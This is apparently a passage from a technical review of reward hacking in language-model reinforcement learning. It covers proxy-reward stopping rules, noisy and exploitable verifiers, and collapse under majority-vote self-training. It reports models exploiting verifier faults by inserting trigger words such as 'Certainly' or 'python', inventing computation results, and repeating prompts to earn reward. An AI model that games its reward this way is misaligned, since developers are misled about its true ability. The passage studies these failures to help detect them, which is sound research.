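The rule is hard to apply to language models because its geometry counts every possible answer equally. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ answers of ten tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. A pretrained model gives these almost no probability, so it starts very close to the boundary of the polytope. Training then shifts probability among a tiny fraction of the answers, and each step is nearly perpendicular to the proxy's direction. Applied literally, the rule would end the run at the first step unless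 $\varphi$ were practically zero.

The square root of the KL divergence is a measure of distance that suits language models better, but with it the rule would stop training either immediately or never. The proxy scores in Gao and colleagues' runs rose roughly in proportion to this distance throughout, so the rate of gain would hardly change.

The limit on the proxy's error is even harder to supply. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from the amount of training data or from expert judgements of the true reward. If the estimate is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and the true reward can fall as far as it would without the rule. They also posted about the paper, under the same title, *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. One reader objected there that a good proxy typically fails by breaking down completely in unfamiliar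 conditions, and gave the example of a colonial government that paid for dead snakes and got snake farms. The objection applies to reward models because they fail in the same way on unfamiliar answers.

Another reader doubted that reinforcement learning on language models resembles ascent through this polytope. An update changes weights that all prompts share, and it reinforces only answers that the model has sampled. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a theoretical study of imperfect rewards, finds that the effect of a reward error depends on the proxy, the initial policy and the learning algorithm together. A single angle doesn't account for the initial policy or the learning algorithm. In principle, an irregular path wouldn't break the guarantee, since it only makes the rule stop too soon. In practice, the developer would also have to estimate each small gain from a sample of answers,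 and a sample that overstated the gain could make them miss the point to stop.

### A correlation in place of the angle

Later work makes the limit on the proxy's error easier to measure. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, replace the angle with $r$, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over the behaviour of the starting policy $\pi_0$. For a chatbot, a developer could estimate $r$ before training by having people rate a sample of the model's answers. The proxy may be badly wrong about answers that the starting policy rarely gives. To allow for this, the theorem subtracts a penalty that grows as the policy moves away:

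$$\frac{J_R(\pi)-J_R(\pi_0)}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac1r\left(\frac{J_{\hat R}(\pi)-J_{\hat R}(\pi_0)}{\sigma_{\hat R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

Here $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_{\hat R}$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the starting policy, and $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) is a divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures that penalises newly common behaviour much more heavily than KL does. If the right side is positive, the true reward has improved. A developer could therefore compute the right side for every checkpoint and keep the checkpoint with the highest value.

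For language models, this guarantee stops being useful early. At a KL divergence of $K$ nats, $\chi^2$ is at least $e^K - 1$. With a good proxy ($r = 0.8$), the proxy score at 2 nats must have risen by at least 1.5 standard deviations before the formula guarantees any improvement, which is possible. At 10 nats it must have risen by at least 89 standard deviations, which no realistic score would do. The true reward may well be higher at that point, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

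Laidlaw and colleagues use the formula mainly as a training objective, with the $\chi^2$ term as a penalty. In their RLHF experiment, modelled on Gao and colleagues', the starting policy had a true reward of 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered it to 9.16, while training with the best $\chi^2$ penalty raised it to 16.94 and with the best KL penalty to 16.81. The difference between the two penalties is small given the variation between runs. Both penalty strengths were the ones that gave the highest true reward, which a developer normally can't observe.

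Penalising changes in occupancy rather than in individual actions matters more in long tasks, where small changes in behaviour add up. In a simulation of insulin dosing, policies that stayed close to the starting policy at each step could still bring patients to dangerous glucose levels. Penalising changes in each action gave no improvement on the starting policy, while penalising changes in occupancy closed most of the gap with a policy trained on the true reward. The two kinds of KL penalty are equivalent for chatbots, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations. For those agents, the developer would have to train a second network to estimate the occupancy term, so any guarantee would depend on the accuracy of that estimate.

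*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) extends the idea to training against a worst case, and shows that this too is equivalent to adding a penalty. But a penalty can miss as much improvement as a cautious stopping rule. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any $r$ strictly between 0 and 1, there are problems in which a policy could improve on both rewards but their formula never certifies an improvement. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) looked for the same problem in gridworlds. For each gridworld, it compared a safe starting policy, a policy that exploited the proxy and a policy trained on the true reward, and checked whether any strength of occupancy penalty would rank the policy trained on the true reward first. In many cases none did, because a penalty strong enough to rule out the exploit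 also ruled out the genuine improvement.

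## Verifiers that make mistakes: slow learning, plateau or collapse

In RLVR the proxy reward is a verdict of right or wrong, so it can differ from the true reward only by rejecting a correct answer (a false negative) or accepting a wrong one (a false positive). Both errors are common. An exact-match checker may reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2", and unit tests may pass a program that fails on inputs they don't cover. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an audit that found that 38.5% of 226,000 answers rejected by a rule-based checker were correct. It also cites language models used as judges that approved an answer consisting of a single colon.

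The effect of a verifier's errors on training depends largely on whether the model can learn to cause or avoid them. Random errors occur regardless of an answer's content and mostly slow training. Systematic errors depend on features of the answer that the model can change, such as its format or a particular word. These errors can slow training, halt its progress or ruin the model.

### Random errors and the speed of learning

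Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe a verifier with random errors by two rates. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of right answers that it rejects. They combine the two into

$$J = 1 - \mathrm{FPR} - \mathrm{FNR},$$

which is the chance that the verifier accepts a right answer minus the chance that it accepts a wrong one. A perfect verifier has $J = 1$, a coin toss has $J = 0$, and a verifier with negative $J$ favours wrong answers.

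For a single prompt, let $p$ be the probability that the policy answers wrongly. Under GRPO with small updates and no KL penalty, and ignoring the luck of sampling, $p$ changes over training time $t$ as

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\,\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

- $\eta$ is the learning rate.
- $J/\sigma$ is the average advantage of a right answer minus that of a wrong one. A right answer earns $J$ more reward on average, and GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, $\sigma$. Here $\sigma^2 = q(1-q)$, where $q = \mathrm{FPR} + J(1-p)$ is the share of all answers that the verifier accepts.
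- $p^2(1-p)^2$ is the product of two equal factors. One $p(1-p)$ arises because an update contrasts right answers with wrong ones and has little to contrast when nearly all are of one kind. The other arises because a given change in the network's internal scores moves a probability near 0 or 1 much less than one near a half.

The last term is 28 times smaller at $p = 0.95$ than at $p = 0.5$, so prompts that the model nearly always gets wrong improve slowly even with a perfect verifier.

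Only $J$ can be negative, so its sign determines the direction of learning. If $J > 0$, wrong answers eventually disappear. If $J = 0$, the policy drifts without learning, and if $J < 0$, wrong answers replace correct ones. The equation also implies that any verifier with $J > 0$ eventually produces the same accuracy as a perfect one.

Rad and colleagues tested this on code generation. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 10,239 Python problems and flipped the unit tests' verdicts at random. They ran each setting five times, with 1,410 steps per run. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

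| $J$ | FPR | FNR | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The boundary is where the equation predicts. It's unclear from the experiment whether noisy runs eventually catch up with the clean run, because all of them were still behind when training ended.

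The two settings with $J = 0.3$ differ because $\sigma$ also matters. Rad and colleagues link the better result for false negatives to their formulas for the end of a run, but those formulas predict the opposite, because without false negatives $p$ eventually shrinks like $1/t^2$ instead of $1/t$. These runs ended before reaching that stage. For a prompt with 87% wrong answers, the average at the start, the full equation gives more than twice the learning speed when all the errors are false negatives, which agrees with the better result.

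### Why a patience setting does not carry over

Late in a run with $J > 0$ and some false negatives, the equation simplifies to

$$p \approx \frac{\sigma_0}{\eta J t}, \qquad \sigma_0 = \sqrt{\mathrm{FNR}\,(1-\mathrm{FNR})}.$$

A fairly good verifier with an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 20% has $J = 0.7$, $\sigma_0 = 0.40$ and $\sigma_0/J = 0.57$. A poor verifier with an FPR of 30% and an FNR of 40% has $J = 0.3$, $\sigma_0 = 0.49$ and $\sigma_0/J = 1.63$. With the poor verifier, the model takes about 2.9 times as many steps to reach the same share of wrong answers.

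Suppose the run with the good verifier reaches 10% wrong answers at step 1,000 and 8.7% after 150 more steps, a gain of 1.3 percentage points. The run with the poor verifier reaches 10% at about step 2,860 and 9.5% after 150 more steps, a gain of 0.5 points. A stopping rule tuned on the good verifier might require a gain of at least one point every 150 steps. That rule would let the first run continue and end the second, although in theory both error rates would keep falling toward zero.

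The gap widens if the same verifier grades the validation answers. Measured accuracy is then $\mathrm{FPR} + J \times$ true accuracy, so each point of true accuracy gained adds 0.7 points to measured accuracy under the good verifier and 0.3 under the poor one. Over those 150 steps, measured accuracy rises by 0.9 points in the good run and by 0.15 in the poor one, far less than the usual sampling error. More patience would help here, but only because the errors are random.

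### Errors that a model can learn to exploit

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built systematic errors into an otherwise perfect verifier. The task was arithmetic with decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two open models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO. They used the faulty verifier's reward for training and recorded the true reward from the perfect one. When the verifier made no errors, the reward rose from about 0.2 to 0.9. The table gives each model's accuracy on 500 new problems after training.

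| Error in the verifier | Qwen | OLMo | Course of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Ideal |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts numbers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
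| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

The false negatives did little lasting harm because the models learned to avoid them. When the verifier rejected answers with the formula marker, the models dropped the marker and then learned arithmetic as usual. In a more extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English, which at first was nearly all of them. Qwen switched to Chinese. OLMo filled its answers with repeated English words, which the language-identification software did not classify as English. Both models then improved after a longer delay. An early-stopping rule with short patience could have ended either run before the model learned to avoid the false negatives.

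A plateau can't always be avoided. If a verifier rejects every answer to questions in some field, the model gets no learning signal there, and its performance in that field will at best level off.

The models exploited false positives. With the 10% tolerance, the FPR rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every answer then earned the full reward, so the models had little to learn from and progress stalled. With the "Certainly" error, the models learned to open with that word and still did most of the arithmetic correctly. With the "python" error, they wrote Python code that they could not run and then made up a result. For the problem above, whose answer is 79.637, one such response gave −33.054.

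The same pattern appeared in three repeats with different random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model. The main limitation is that the researchers planted each fault by hand in a single, simple task.

### What separates a plateau from a collapse

To explain why one word held the models back and another ruined them, Egashira and colleagues introduce the conditional advantage of a trigger. Let $S_t$ be the sampled answers that contain the trigger $t$, and let $A^*(y)$ be the advantage that a perfect verifier would give answer $y$. Then

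$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y).$$

If $C(t)$ is positive, answers with the trigger are better than the average answer to the same question, so rewarding the trigger partly rewards good answers. If $C(t)$ is negative, the verifier rewards behaviour that is associated with wrong answers.

They tested the idea with three-word phrases that OLMo already used in 5% to 15% of its answers. Each run rewarded one phrase and lasted up to 300 steps.

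| Phrase | Share of answers at the start | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

The two phrases with positive values became more common along with correct answers, and both runs levelled off. "Reason step by" was common and tended to appear in wrong answers. The model ended up repeating the prompt over and over, which earned the reward without any arithmetic. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but was half as common. Correct answers also earned rewards and mostly lacked this phrase, so it gradually disappeared before the model could exploit it.

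The size of the initial error is therefore a poor guide to the outcome. In another test, the researchers narrowed the verifier's tolerance to accept only near misses that were too high, or only those that were too low. Each version accepts fewer wrong answers than the two-sided tolerance, yet training went worse, especially for OLMo. This is probably because a one-sided tolerance steadily pushes the model's answers away from the correct value, whereas a two-sided tolerance keeps that value in the middle of the accepted range.

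The outcome also depends on the starting model. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen never wrote "python" during training, so the error that had made the other models collapse did it no harm. Even with the same model and verifier, the outcome can depend on chance. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with a language model as judge in which 10 runs differed only in their random seeds, and 5 of them collapsed.

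A developer could estimate $C(t)$ before training by accurately grading a sample of the starting model's answers. But this requires knowing which triggers to look for, and a developer who knew that could usually fix the verifier instead.

### What the developer sees when the decision is due

A delayed run needs more training steps, while a run that has plateaued needs a better verifier. In both cases, the learning curve can appear to flatten below the level the developer hoped for. Egashira and colleagues class OLMo's run with random false negatives as delayed, but after 500 steps its accuracy was still 13.5 percentage points below that of the clean run. A developer without the clean run for comparison could not tell whether the gap would close.

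A falling curve is not conclusive evidence of a lasting collapse either. When the verifier accepted answers containing "python" only 80% of the time, Qwen's true reward began to collapse as before but started to recover after about step 100. When it accepted them 50% of the time, neither model exploited the error.

As with reward models, held-out problems do not help if the same scorer grades them. With the "python" error, the held-out score would approach 100% as true accuracy approached zero, so a rule that keeps the highest-scoring checkpoint would select one of the worst models of the run. With the "Certainly" error, the score would also approach 100%, and the developer would mistake a stalled run for a finished one.

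The trend in the error rates is more informative than their starting level. Random errors have constant rates by definition, whereas the FPR climbs when a model learns to exploit a fault. At each evaluation, a developer could have people or a more accurate verifier re-mark a small sample of answers. 100 wrong answers are enough to distinguish an FPR of 20% from one of 90%. If the rates hold steady and $J$ is positive, it is reasonable to keep training. If the FPR is climbing, more training is unlikely to help until someone repairs the verifier.

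The FPR can rise even if the model isn't exploiting a fault in the verifier, because stronger models can make mistakes that are harder to spot. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. In either case, an error rate measured before training soon becomes outdated.

The developer can also use the accurate verifier during training, though its cost means only occasionally. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty verifier with the perfect one at regular intervals. When they did this every tenth step, the runs that had plateaued were only delayed. The "python" run still collapsed, slightly more slowly, and they had to use the perfect verifier every second step to prevent the collapse.

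In most of these runs, the models kept using the trigger and the FPR still rose to 100%, but they learned to combine the trigger with correct arithmetic. The faulty verifier then gave every answer the same reward, so the models learned only from the steps with the perfect verifier. A mixed run can therefore make real progress despite a high FPR, and the developer should judge it by the perfect verifier's scores alone.

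### How much noise training tolerates

Researchers have reached apparently opposite conclusions about noise in RLVR. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) found that training was surprisingly robust to it. They reversed the reward for every answer to a random 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards, on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Training failed when they reversed half the rewards, where $J$ reaches zero. Robustness also depends on the model. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of rewards reversed, even though $J$ was 0.4 and Rad and colleagues' equation predicts only a delay.

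Lv and colleagues suggest that a wrong answer often contains sound reasoning, so rewarding it still reinforces useful habits from pretraining. To test this, they rewarded phrases such as "First I need to" and never checked the answers. Although accuracy peaked at 70.2%, close to the other runs, it then declined because the model kept revisiting its reasoning until it hit the length limit.

They also expected reversing the rewards of individual answers to have little effect on the final result. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tested both kinds of noise in code training. Gupta and Joshi report that reversing up to 15% of whole groups lowered scores by less than 2 points, while reversing 10% of individual answers lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7.

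Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, found more damage from noise and proposed two ways to correct for it. Their backward correction replaces the observed reward $\tilde r$ with

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \mathrm{FPR}}{J}.$$

With an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 20%, an accepted answer gets a corrected reward of 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. Right answers then receive exactly 1 on average, and wrong answers 0. The correction requires both error rates, and dividing by a small $J$ magnifies the noise in each update.

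The forward correction requires only the FNR. It multiplies the update for an accepted answer by FNR and the update for a rejected one by FNR − 1 (here 0.2 and −0.8). These weights average to zero over right answers and to $-J$ over wrong ones, so the expected update makes wrong answers less likely.

GRPO's usual normalisation within each group undoes both corrections, because it gives 1.29 and −0.14 the same advantages as 1 and 0. Cai and colleagues therefore insert the corrected values after normalisation. To estimate the FNR during training, they send a random sample of rejected answers to a small language model and count how many it accepts. Using this estimate in the forward correction raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points over the plain checker, depending on the model. Egashira and colleagues regard the correction as effectively a change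 of learning rate. That fits Rad and colleagues' equation, in which random noise with $J > 0$ alters the speed of learning but not its direction.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) is the strongest challenge to the claims of robustness. Some earlier work had reported good results from training on labels that were supposedly all wrong. Zhu and Kang rechecked one such dataset, built from a model's own mistakes, and found that at least 16.4% of its "wrong" labels were right. After they removed these, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9 percentage points lower on MATH-500 than with clean labels, and no better than a model rewarded only for putting an answer in a box. With half the labels wrong, none of five modified algorithms consistently improved on plain GRPO, including the forward correction, which was given the true noise rate.

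The two sides' results are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Reversing 40% of rewards lowered the MATH-500 score of Lv and colleagues' model by 3.8 points, and Zhu and Kang's models lost more than 3 points on the same benchmark with half the labels wrong. Lv and colleagues call their loss small compared with a gain of 67 points over the starting model, while Zhu and Kang compare theirs with what training on clean data would have achieved.

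The kind of error accounts for much of the remaining disagreement. Random reversals favour no particular mistake, so their effects tend to cancel across thousands of questions. Zhu and Kang's wrong labels were answers that the model already tended to give. On a mislabelled question, the verifier rewards the same favoured mistake on every pass through the data and always rejects the right answer. The FNR for that question is 100%, so its $J$ is negative even if the average over the dataset is positive. The corrections fail because they assume that, among wrong answers, the verifier is equally likely to accept any of them. (A milder violation did not defeat them. When Cai and colleagues made the error rates depend on the answer's format, the forward correction raised average accuracy from 17.6% to 31.9%.)

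Differences in training matter too. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points. Training ran for a fixed number of epochs, with a KL penalty but without the usual limit on the size of each update. Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that with a KL penalty the policy settles at an accuracy that depends on $J$, so extra steps would not recover all the lost points. The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy used a Qwen model. Qwen2.5-Math can complete many MATH-500 problems from their opening words, which suggests that it saw them in pretraining.

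Systematic false positives can be harmless if the model never learns to exploit them. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Gupta and Joshi compared training on a standard set of Python tests, which accepts some wrong programs, with training on a repaired set. They report that the faulty tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but left held-out accuracy almost unchanged. The share of reward going to wrong programs did not grow over 800 steps.

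In Zhu and Kang's runs, the best stopping point depended on the labels. Average accuracy climbed until about step 600 with clean labels, but with entirely wrong labels it peaked at about step 200 and then fell, although the training reward was on average 149% higher than in the clean run. A run length tuned on clean data would have been three times too long, and the training reward would not have revealed the drop in accuracy. In a separate experiment on database queries, Zhu and Kang trained until the training reward leveled off, to avoid tuning the run length on their test benchmark. For the models trained on the uncorrected data, 62% of the labels used to compute that reward were wrong.

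## Models that reward themselves by majority vote

The most damaging labels in Zhu and Kang's experiments were wrong answers that the model already tended to give. A model that trains on its own majority vote produces such labels itself. For each problem, it generates a group of rollouts, and the most common final answer counts as correct. Rollouts with that answer get a reward of 1, and the others get 0. The update is the same as in RLVR.

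The method needs no answer key, so developers can use it on unlabelled problems. When they train on the same problems they want solved, it is called test-time reinforcement learning. Accuracy usually rises at first, but in long runs on many problems it later falls, sometimes almost to zero. The stopping point therefore matters a great deal, but the developer may have no labelled problems to help find it.

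### How the vote strengthens its winner

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive the effect from the usual objective of reward minus KL penalty. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy gives the current majority answer. If training fully optimised the objective against that vote, with the current policy as the reference, the probability would become

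$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

Fully optimizing this reward multiplies the majority answer's odds, $p/(1-p)$, by $e^{1/\beta}$. A real update raises them by less. The same answer is then more likely to win the next vote, which raises its odds again, whether or not it is correct.

In a simple example, two prompts each have two possible answers, and every update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by 1.5. The correct answer starts with a probability of 60% on the first prompt and 40% on the second.

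| Updates | Agreement with the majority (both prompts) | Accuracy on the first prompt | Accuracy on the second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 69% | 69% | 31% |
| 2 | 77% | 77% | 23% |
| 5 | 92% | 92% | 8% |
| 10 | 99% | 99% | 1% |

This process is called sharpening. He et al. prove that $p$ converges to 1 if the same answer keeps winning the vote and every update raises $p$.

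With few samples, chance can change which answer wins the majority vote. On the second prompt, the right answer wins 21% of the time with 15 samples, but only about 5% of the time with 65. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate this sampling error from the error that occurs when the policy's most likely answer is wrong. More samples reduce the first error but not the second, so on a prompt like this one they make the label wrong more often.

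### Why accuracy rises first

Sharpening alone can bring the accuracy of single answers up to that of the initial majority vote, but real runs can do better. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base by majority vote and tested it on hard problems outside the training set. The majority answer was initially wrong on 66 of these problems. After 20 training steps, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would explain.

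Their explanation is that all prompts share the same weights. At practical batch sizes, less than 1% of the change in the model's output on a prompt comes from that prompt's own contribution to the update. Correct votes push the weights in a common direction, so their effects add up, while the errors from wrong votes point in unrelated directions and mostly cancel. In the first training batch, 76 prompts had a wrong majority, yet the full update made right answers more likely on 82% of them.

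Rewarding a model for being confident in what it writes produces errors that cancel out less than those from majority vote, because confidence rewards favour the same kind of answer on every prompt. Wilson and colleagues compared the average update direction under each reward with the average under true labels, on a scale where 1 means identical. Majority vote scored 0.997, and a reward for self-certainty scored 0.90.

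Even for majority vote, the match holds only for individual steps. Errors accumulated over successive steps slightly faster than in a random walk. After 20 steps of training on majority-vote rewards, a vote among 64 answers was right on 77.2% of the MATH-500 problems, up from 74.7%, compared with 84.5% when training on true labels.

### The fall

He et al. ran much longer experiments, mostly with Qwen3-1.7B-Base and about 17,000 competition problems. At first, majority-vote training matched or beat training with true labels on three benchmarks. Then accuracy fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising. They compared five rewards that need no labels, tuning the settings for each one.

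| Reward | What earns it | How the run goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Giving the most common final answer | Accuracy declines gradually |
| Self-certainty | Next-token predictions far from uniform | Accuracy declines gradually |
| Probability | A high probability for the whole response | Responses become too short |
| Token-level entropy | Little uncertainty about each next token | Text becomes repetitive |
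| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability per token | Text becomes repetitive |

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks with every token and favours short responses. Averaging per token removes this bias, but the model can raise the average by padding the response with predictable text.

The researchers also varied the sampling temperature, the mini-batch size, the KL penalty and the number of rollouts. Nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. The most stable combination delayed the collapse until about step 1,000, or roughly four passes through the data.

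In the extreme case, the model gives the same answer to every problem. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, noted that answering "0" every time would satisfy a majority vote. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that did this. On a problem about how much sucrose a solution needed, one rollout correctly worked out 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer, as did every other rollout in the group. In a run described in *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), the model settled on the answer 1. Its training reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, which is about the share of problems whose correct answer is 1.

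### The starting model and the Model Collapse Step

How soon a model collapses depends heavily on the starting model. In He and colleagues' tests, nearly all of Qwen2.5-1.5B's rewards were wrong by step 200. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a related model that had already had supervised fine-tuning on reasoning, kept more than 80% of its rewards correct throughout. Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, and a fine-tuned version lasted longer.

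He and colleagues use this difference to measure how well a model suits reinforcement learning. Their measure, the Model Collapse Step, is the training step at which reward accuracy falls below 1% under majority-vote training. Reward accuracy is the share of rewards that match those an answer key would give. Below 1%, the vote rewards nearly every answer even though nearly all of them are wrong.

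Across seven Qwen, Llama and OLMo models, those that collapsed later also gained more on AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition, from ordinary RLVR with true labels. The step at which a model collapsed predicted these gains at least as well as the usual measure, which compares a model's success rate in 256 attempts with its success rate in one. With settings chosen to cause collapse quickly, the seven models collapsed at steps 14 to 195. These runs used 1.19 billion tokens in total, 5.6 times fewer than training all seven with labels. The settings affect when models collapse, but the ranking of the models stayed fairly stable. Seven models and one small benchmark are weak evidence for a general rule.

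The Model Collapse Step helps a developer choose a model, but it cannot be used to decide when to end a run, because the best checkpoint is long past by the time reward accuracy falls to 1%. He et al. list the measure as needing no ground truth. The training needs none, but computing reward accuracy as they define it requires an answer key.

### Why more problems can make things worse

He et al. trained on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, for 600 steps each. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those with 512 or more collapsed. They also trained on 32 problems chosen because the model's initial majority answer was wrong on nearly all of them. The model became more confident in its wrong answers to those problems but improved on two other benchmarks. The researchers suggest that with so few problems the model memorises individual answers without changing its general behaviour.

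Sharpening one prompt at a time doesn't explain why a larger set should drag every problem towards the same answer. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, published in October, traces this to the weights that problems share. In Ding's model there are $N$ problems with two possible answers, + and −. Let $z_i$ be the log-odds that the policy answers + to problem $i$, and $p_i$ the corresponding probability. With votes among three samples, $z_i$ changes on average as

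$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle, \qquad F(z_i) = p_i(1-p_i)(2p_i-1).$$

The first term is ordinary sharpening through weights that affect only problem $i$. It shrinks as $N$ grows because training visits each problem less often. The second term comes from a shared weight, such as a general bias towards +, which training updates on every problem. Here $\langle F\rangle$ is the average of $F$ over all problems, $\lambda$ is the strength of the coupling and $\eta$ is the learning rate.

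If half the problems lean towards + and half towards −, $\langle F\rangle$ is zero and the shared weight does not change. If sampling noise then tilts every problem slightly towards +, problems that already lean to + sharpen faster and those that lean to − sharpen more slowly, so the average tilts further. This feedback operates while the probabilities lie between 21% and 79%. Outside that range, the probabilities are close enough to 0% or 100% to damp the tilt.

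The outcome is a race. Individual problems take a time proportional to $N$ to become decided, while the shared bias grows at a rate that doesn't depend on $N$. Collapse therefore sets in above a critical number of problems,

$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 \ln\big[F^\star/F(a)\big]},$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the initial tilt, $a$ is the initial log-odds of each problem's favourite answer and $F^\star$ is the largest value of $F$. In simulations with $\lambda = 0.1$ and favourites that started at 62%, the threshold was about 536 problems. Above it, the reward rose to 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, the level of chance. Populations in which every favourite started above 79% never collapsed.

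Ding also trained a small Transformer to compare sums of digits. A version built without a shared direction never collapsed, and adding a strong shared direction back made almost every run collapse.

A developer can use the theory to estimate the risk of collapse before training by measuring the couplings and the initial confidence, which requires no labels. In the Transformer experiments, estimates based on these measurements ranked the runs by risk fairly well but were too low. Simulations based on the measurements predicted the more likely outcome in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. One network with an estimated risk of practically zero collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Ding did not test pretrained language models, and the risk estimate does not show at which step to stop training.

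During training, a developer could instead track how often the model gives the same answer to different problems. A sharp rise would be a good reason to stop, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that training is going well. When Ding added a bonus that kept the answers balanced, the network learned a different arbitrary rule, and accuracy still fell to chance.

### When correct answers die out

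Damage can also build up problem by problem. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Lin, Kuai and colleagues tracked individual problems during the training of three models. They classed 21.6% of problems as degraded and only 0.7% as newly learned. Most of the gain in average accuracy came from problems the model could already solve.

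On problems where the model settled on a wrong answer, the correct answer often did well in the votes early in training. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, the correct answer won about 58% of the votes on these problems at the start and almost none by the final third of training. Lin and colleagues call the early period, when the correct answer can still win, the extinction window. Once a wrong answer has taken over, the model rarely samples the correct one, and gets no reward when it does because that answer doesn't match the majority.

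The extent of the damage is uncertain. For this model and benchmark, the paper classifies 53.8% of problems as degraded and reports that the share of correct answers on those problems fell by an average of 63 percentage points. That alone would lower overall accuracy by 34 points, yet the paper reports a rise from 43.9% to 52.1%, so the two results can hardly come from the same checkpoint.

Lin and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no labels, called the flip rate. It is the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one step to the next. The flip rate peaks while votes are contested and falls as they settle, before test accuracy visibly drops. This makes it the more useful of the two signals during a run, but it falls just as much when votes settle on the right answers. Lin and colleagues use it to adjust training on individual problems, by shrinking the rewards for unstable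 votes and skipping some updates on problems where a contested vote has settled. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 42.3% to 45.5%. The method works best when initial accuracy is between 30% and 70%, and its thresholds need tuning for each dataset, which is hard to do without labels.

### Agreement as a validation score, and what a few labels buy

Agreement, confidence and flip rate follow the same course on both prompts in the first table, but accuracy goes to 99% on one and 1% on the other. Therefore, no score computed only from the distribution of the model's answers can distinguish the two prompts.

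Over a full run, agreement can rise whether the model stays healthy or collapses. It approached 100% in He and colleagues' healthy run on 32 problems. As with a faulty verifier, held-out problems don't help distinguish the two cases. A model that answers 1 to everything also has complete agreement on new problems, so early stopping based on agreement would keep one of the worst checkpoints.

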